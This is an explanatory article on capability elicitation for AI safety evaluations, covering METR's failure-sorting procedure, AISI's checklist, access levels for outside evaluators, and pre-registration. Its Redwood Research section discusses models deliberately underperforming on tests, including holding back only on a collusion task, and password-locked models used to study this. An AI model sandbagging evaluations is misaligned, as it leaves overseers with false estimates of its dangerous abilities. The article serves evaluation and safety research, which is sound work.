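A safety evaluator needs to know what score the people who might misuse a model could reach with it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that these people differ in how well they can elicit a model, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing they can afford. METR (2024) gives three reasons for testing more than the released model. Someone could steal the parameters and fine-tune the model, users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools, and a developer could have trained the model to fail the tasks in the evaluation.

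### METR's procedure

The guidelines that METR published in March 2024 aim to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of extra elicitation, without making the evaluator do all that work. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model basic fine-tuning and good tools. It should at least be able to reason before acting, run commands and see the results, and keep track of tasks too long for it to read at once.
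2. Run it on a set of development tasks, read the failures and sort them by cause.
3. Fix the causes and run it again. Stop when no easily fixable failures remain and the major types of failure have received attention, or at least the top five if new types keep appearing.
4. Run the model on separate test tasks.
5. Look for warning signs, explain why the model failed on each test task, and write a report.

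The procedure depends on sorting the failures correctly. METR uses three categories:

- *Spurious* failures have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the harness may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. A model that checks every step can run out of tokens on a long task, but less checking could cause mistakes elsewhere.

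When a spurious failure appears on a test task, the evaluator can fix it and rerun the task, or count it as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The evaluator can treat tradeoffs as spurious failures, or try to fix them on the development tasks and accept whatever failures remain.

Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 test tasks. Of its 60 failures, 12 are spurious, because the model refused or never saw the full instructions. Another 8 are tradeoffs, because it ran out of tokens by checking too much. In the other 40, it reasoned wrongly. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 52, and counting the tradeoffs too raises it to 60. Both figures are probably too high, because some of those runs would have failed later for another reason. But for a safety evaluator, modestly overestimating capability is usually less dangerous than underestimating it.

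It can be hard to tell a spurious failure from a real one. METR suggests that spurious failures caused by a model's habits should recur in the same form, and that an attentive person without expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct them. But METR lists trouble using information from earlier in a task as an example of a real failure. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to have this trouble on ARC-AGI-3 because the harness was discarding its reasoning. An evaluator who looked only at the model's moves could easily have called the failure real and left the score uncorrected.

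Evaluators can also find problems by checking the results. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluator tuned the setup too closely to the development tasks. METR also says that excluding or repeating faulty runs should not lower the total score. If it does, the evaluator may be trying to make the model look safe.

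At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance. Ideally, a second team then tries to prove them wrong. Nicholas Carlini in effect did this for CORE-Bench.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. In its overview of the guidelines, METR added that finding and repairing failures can take a lot of work, and that misclassifying them can make the final estimate too low or too high.

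### How much margin to leave

The evaluator also has to allow for elicitation that improves after the test. In an example protocol published with the guidelines, METR (2024) shows how a score could lead to a decision. It groups tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and each level takes four times as long as the one before. Then

L = sum of the average success rates at each level

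horizon in hours = 4^L / 60

Suppose a model succeeds on all level 0 tasks, 90% of those at level 1, 60% at level 2, 30% at level 3 and none above that. Then L is 2.8, and the horizon is about 49 minutes. If a better harness raises the success rates at levels 2 and 3 to 80% and 60%, L rises to 3.3 and the horizon doubles to 97 minutes.

METR thought that a model with a measured horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, meaning a risk above 0.1%. The model in the example would fall below that line with the first harness and above it with the second. METR meant the line to be very conservative, so the gap between the two results might be harmless, but an evaluator can rely on the safety margin only if it is larger than the gap. METR had only rough estimates of such gaps, from its experiment with GPT-4. The one-hour line dates from 2024 and is of little use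 for today's leading models, since AISI has estimated horizons of up to about 14 hours on cybersecurity tasks.

Evaluators also need a margin for chance variation in results. If a developer's safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, METR recommends repeating all the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early. Otherwise, the developer should treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it accounts only for sampling error, not weak elicitation.

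METR also wanted to avoid excessive caution. It designed the protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. It expected that the right response to a worrying score would often be to pause and run better tests before taking expensive precautions.

### AISI's protocol

AISI has a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. Researchers first establish a baseline score so they can measure how much a new prompt or tool adds. They also choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot, which can expose a broken tool before they spend the whole budget. They then fix what AISI calls egregious failures, check that the model has suitable tools, and try all the prompting techniques that might help, including step-by-step reasoning.

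The researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones, which could correct the bias towards big improvements in published re-runs. But AISI describes this reporting as a way to share knowledge among its own staff, so it helps outsiders only if the results are published. AISI also considers elicitation partly a craft and expects its advice on the more intuitive parts to change. It does not compare results with and without the checklist in its description of the protocol.

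The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the UK belongs, published similar advice in July 2026. It suggests trying two to five questions by hand before any systematic tuning and comparing the early results with the developer's published scores. A large difference may mean a hosting company is running the model badly. The network also advises evaluators to record every setting they tried and rejected, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. Its guide mainly covers automatically graded tests and leaves harness design for agents to other documents, including METR's protocol. Someone testing a model's hacking ability would probably need both kinds of guidance.

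### When can a score serve as an upper bound?

Even after careful elicitation, evaluators have to argue that nobody will get much better performance from the model. Redwood Research divides this into two problems: an outsider may be better at elicitation than the evaluators, and the model may perform better in real use than it did in the test.

The risk of outsiders misusing a model depends on their labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team, a group that plays the attackers, with 100 full-time contractors. This team would probably have more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might use the model, so its best result would be a reasonable upper bound on theirs. A red team also needs enough computing power. One limited to 2.5 million tokens per task can't show what an attacker who will pay for 50 million could do.

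The bound also becomes outdated as harnesses and training methods improve. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation and add safeguards when necessary. If the parameters are public, the red team would have to match everything the research community might invent, which Redwood Research thinks is probably impossible.

The other problem is that the model may hold back during the test, deliberately or not. Evaluators who rely on prompting can use a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has trained to comply with all requests. They then need to list the ways the model might underperform, show that this training removed most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely. The training would probably remove a general reluctance to do harm, because that would show up throughout, but a model that deliberately failed only one crucial test might never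 reveal this during training.

The Redwood Research author thought that the models of the time could barely work out such a strategy. Evaluators would have to recheck that assumption for each new generation. A score far below the trend set by earlier models is one sign of trouble, though progress on many tasks is too irregular for this to be strong evidence. An unsuitable harness could also cause such a score.

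Fine-tuning can provide stronger evidence, but only if three assumptions hold:

- A model that underperforms on the test tasks also does so on the training tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training. If the only task about colluding with other models ends up in the test, a model that holds back only on collusion will escape correction.
- The training penalises underperformance. People can't provide good demonstrations or grades for work that they do worse than the model. Models may also need different methods from people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts, so training them to imitate people might make them worse.
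- The training actually removes the underperformance. There may be too few demonstrations, or the model may never try the better strategy, which leaves reinforcement learning with nothing to reward.

Evaluators can test these assumptions on password-locked models, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. Redwood Research notes that these models were built to underperform, so a model that holds back naturally may respond differently. It also notes that the experiment can only show that a method recovers performance researchers can already observe with the password, not that it reveals an ability nobody knows how to bring out.

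### What outside evaluators may miss

Developers usually decide how much access outside evaluators get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish these levels:

| Access | What evaluators can do | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public product | Abilities that the product's safeguards block |
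| Black-box | Send prompts and read replies, sometimes from a helpful-only version or with the model's reasoning | Abilities that their prompts don't bring out |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune on their own data and see token probabilities | Abilities that appear only after changes to the model's internal activity |
| White-box | Inspect and change that activity, and control how the training works | Abilities that no known method brings out |

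Charnock and colleagues base their argument on existing research and discussions with experts, and they don't measure how many additional dangerous abilities evaluators find at each level of access. The experiments on locked models provide some evidence that deeper access helps, since fine-tuning unlocked a circuit-broken base model that few-shot prompting could not unlock. But prefilling the start of the reply worked about as well without any training, so deeper access is not always necessary.

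Evaluators also need enough time. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, close to METR's estimate of a month. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a suitable harness or repeat failed runs. They may finish the benchmark but have no time to find out why the model failed. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models, so many failures still looked fixable at the end that METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' capabilities.

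More access can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a surprising success and learn more about how people will use the model. But greater access takes staff time from the developer and can expose secrets. For example, outsiders can sometimes work out details of a model's design from its token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators fine-tune and inspect the model through a controlled interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers.

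The US government's testing centre at NIST, the national standards agency, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), developers often give the centre models with reduced or no safeguards. This prevents many refusals that evaluators could mistake for inability, but it doesn't by itself give the centre more than black-box access or let it fine-tune the model.

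### Official rules and what developers disclose

The EU's Code covers elicitation in an appendix to its safety chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must minimise under-elicitation using methods that are at least state of the art. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects people to use it. They include adjusting the computing budget, harness, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. The rule addresses both too little elicitation and elicitation that no real user could match. However, the state of the art can change quickly, as it did with token budgets in cybersecurity.

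Signing the Code of Practice is optional. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later.

US guidance is voluntary and at an earlier stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first public draft in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The international network's July guide still cited that draft, noting that NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation", and took from it the principles that tests should be comparable, realistic and affordable. These principles can conflict, since finding the best setup for each model costs more and makes the settings less alike. The network's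 answer is to grade every model the same way but let prompts differ when the purpose is to learn what each model can do.

The Future of Life Institute checked what eight companies disclosed about their 2025 models against the Code's rule. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits on cybersecurity tests and success within five attempts on some tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These details help a reader judge whether a tight token limit or one unlucky attempt could have caused a low score. To rule out other causes, the reader also needs to know which version of the model ran, which tools it had, and whether anyone fine-tuned it for the task.

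Disclosure can be incomplete in other ways. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues find that recent *system cards*, the reports developers publish about new models, contain very little information about why the developer chose the reported benchmarks or whether it ran others. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the number of attempts on SRE-Bench but mentioned the change of harness on ARC-AGI-3 only in a footnote.

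### Registering a plan in advance

Most countries require researchers to register the plan for a clinical trial before they run it. This makes it harder to hide unwelcome results or keep changing the analysis until it gives the desired answer. Carro and colleagues propose the same for AI evaluations and note that developers have a strong incentive to present their models in a good light. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer could do this by stopping elicitation while the score is still low.

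Nobody can write the best prompt for a new model before seeing it, so an evaluator who stuck rigidly to a plan written in advance could leave a large elicitation gap. It makes more sense to register the amount of effort and the rules for stopping. For example, the plan could allow each model a week of work, three harnesses and up to 20 million tokens per task. It could require the evaluator to continue until two successive changes add less than a point on the development tasks. It would also specify the test tasks and the score that triggers safeguards. Carro and colleagues allow changes to the plan as long as the evaluator documents and justifies them.

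The protocol's demonstration on six examples shows that people can use it, but not that it makes scores more accurate. The evidence that pre-registration reduces false positives comes from other fields. It may help less with false negatives, which are the more serious mistake in a safety evaluation.

### What a new benchmark should report

The following information would help a reader notice under-elicitation. "Tested" means experiments have shown that the condition can change scores or that the check can expose a problem. "Recommended" means the item is supported mainly by expert judgement.

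| What to report | What it can reveal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, hosting company and whether safeguards were on | Hosting faults, or refusals that look like inability | Hosting tested, safeguards recommended |
| Full prompt, harness and grading method, with scores in a second harness | A format or harness that suits some models better than others | Tested |
| Scores at several token budgets and numbers of attempts | A limit that stops a capable model, or a high score that depends on many tries | Tested |
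| Scores after equal fine-tuning, or a statement that this was impossible | Unequal practice with the type of task | Tested, mostly on short questions |
| Reasons for failure in a sample of runs | Cut-off instructions, rejected tool calls and other easily fixed faults | Recommended |
| Scores before and after elicitation, rejected settings, and which questions stayed out of the tuning | Elicitation that stopped too early, or a prompt tuned to the test | Separate questions tested, the rest recommended |
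| Results of the same elicitation method on a password-locked model | A method too weak to find a known ability | Tested in research, optional in METR's guidelines |
| A plan registered in advance, with any changes | Selective reporting | Recommended |

Most of these items take little work once the evaluation is over, because the evaluator already has the settings and the records of each run. Fine-tuning, extra harnesses and large token budgets are expensive, and the international network doesn't say what evaluators with little money should do first. Reading a sample of failures is a sensible start, but it won't catch everything. For example, Kimi K2.7's ClawMark runs in Codex CLI all ended normally, and only running it in a second harness showed how much better the model could do.
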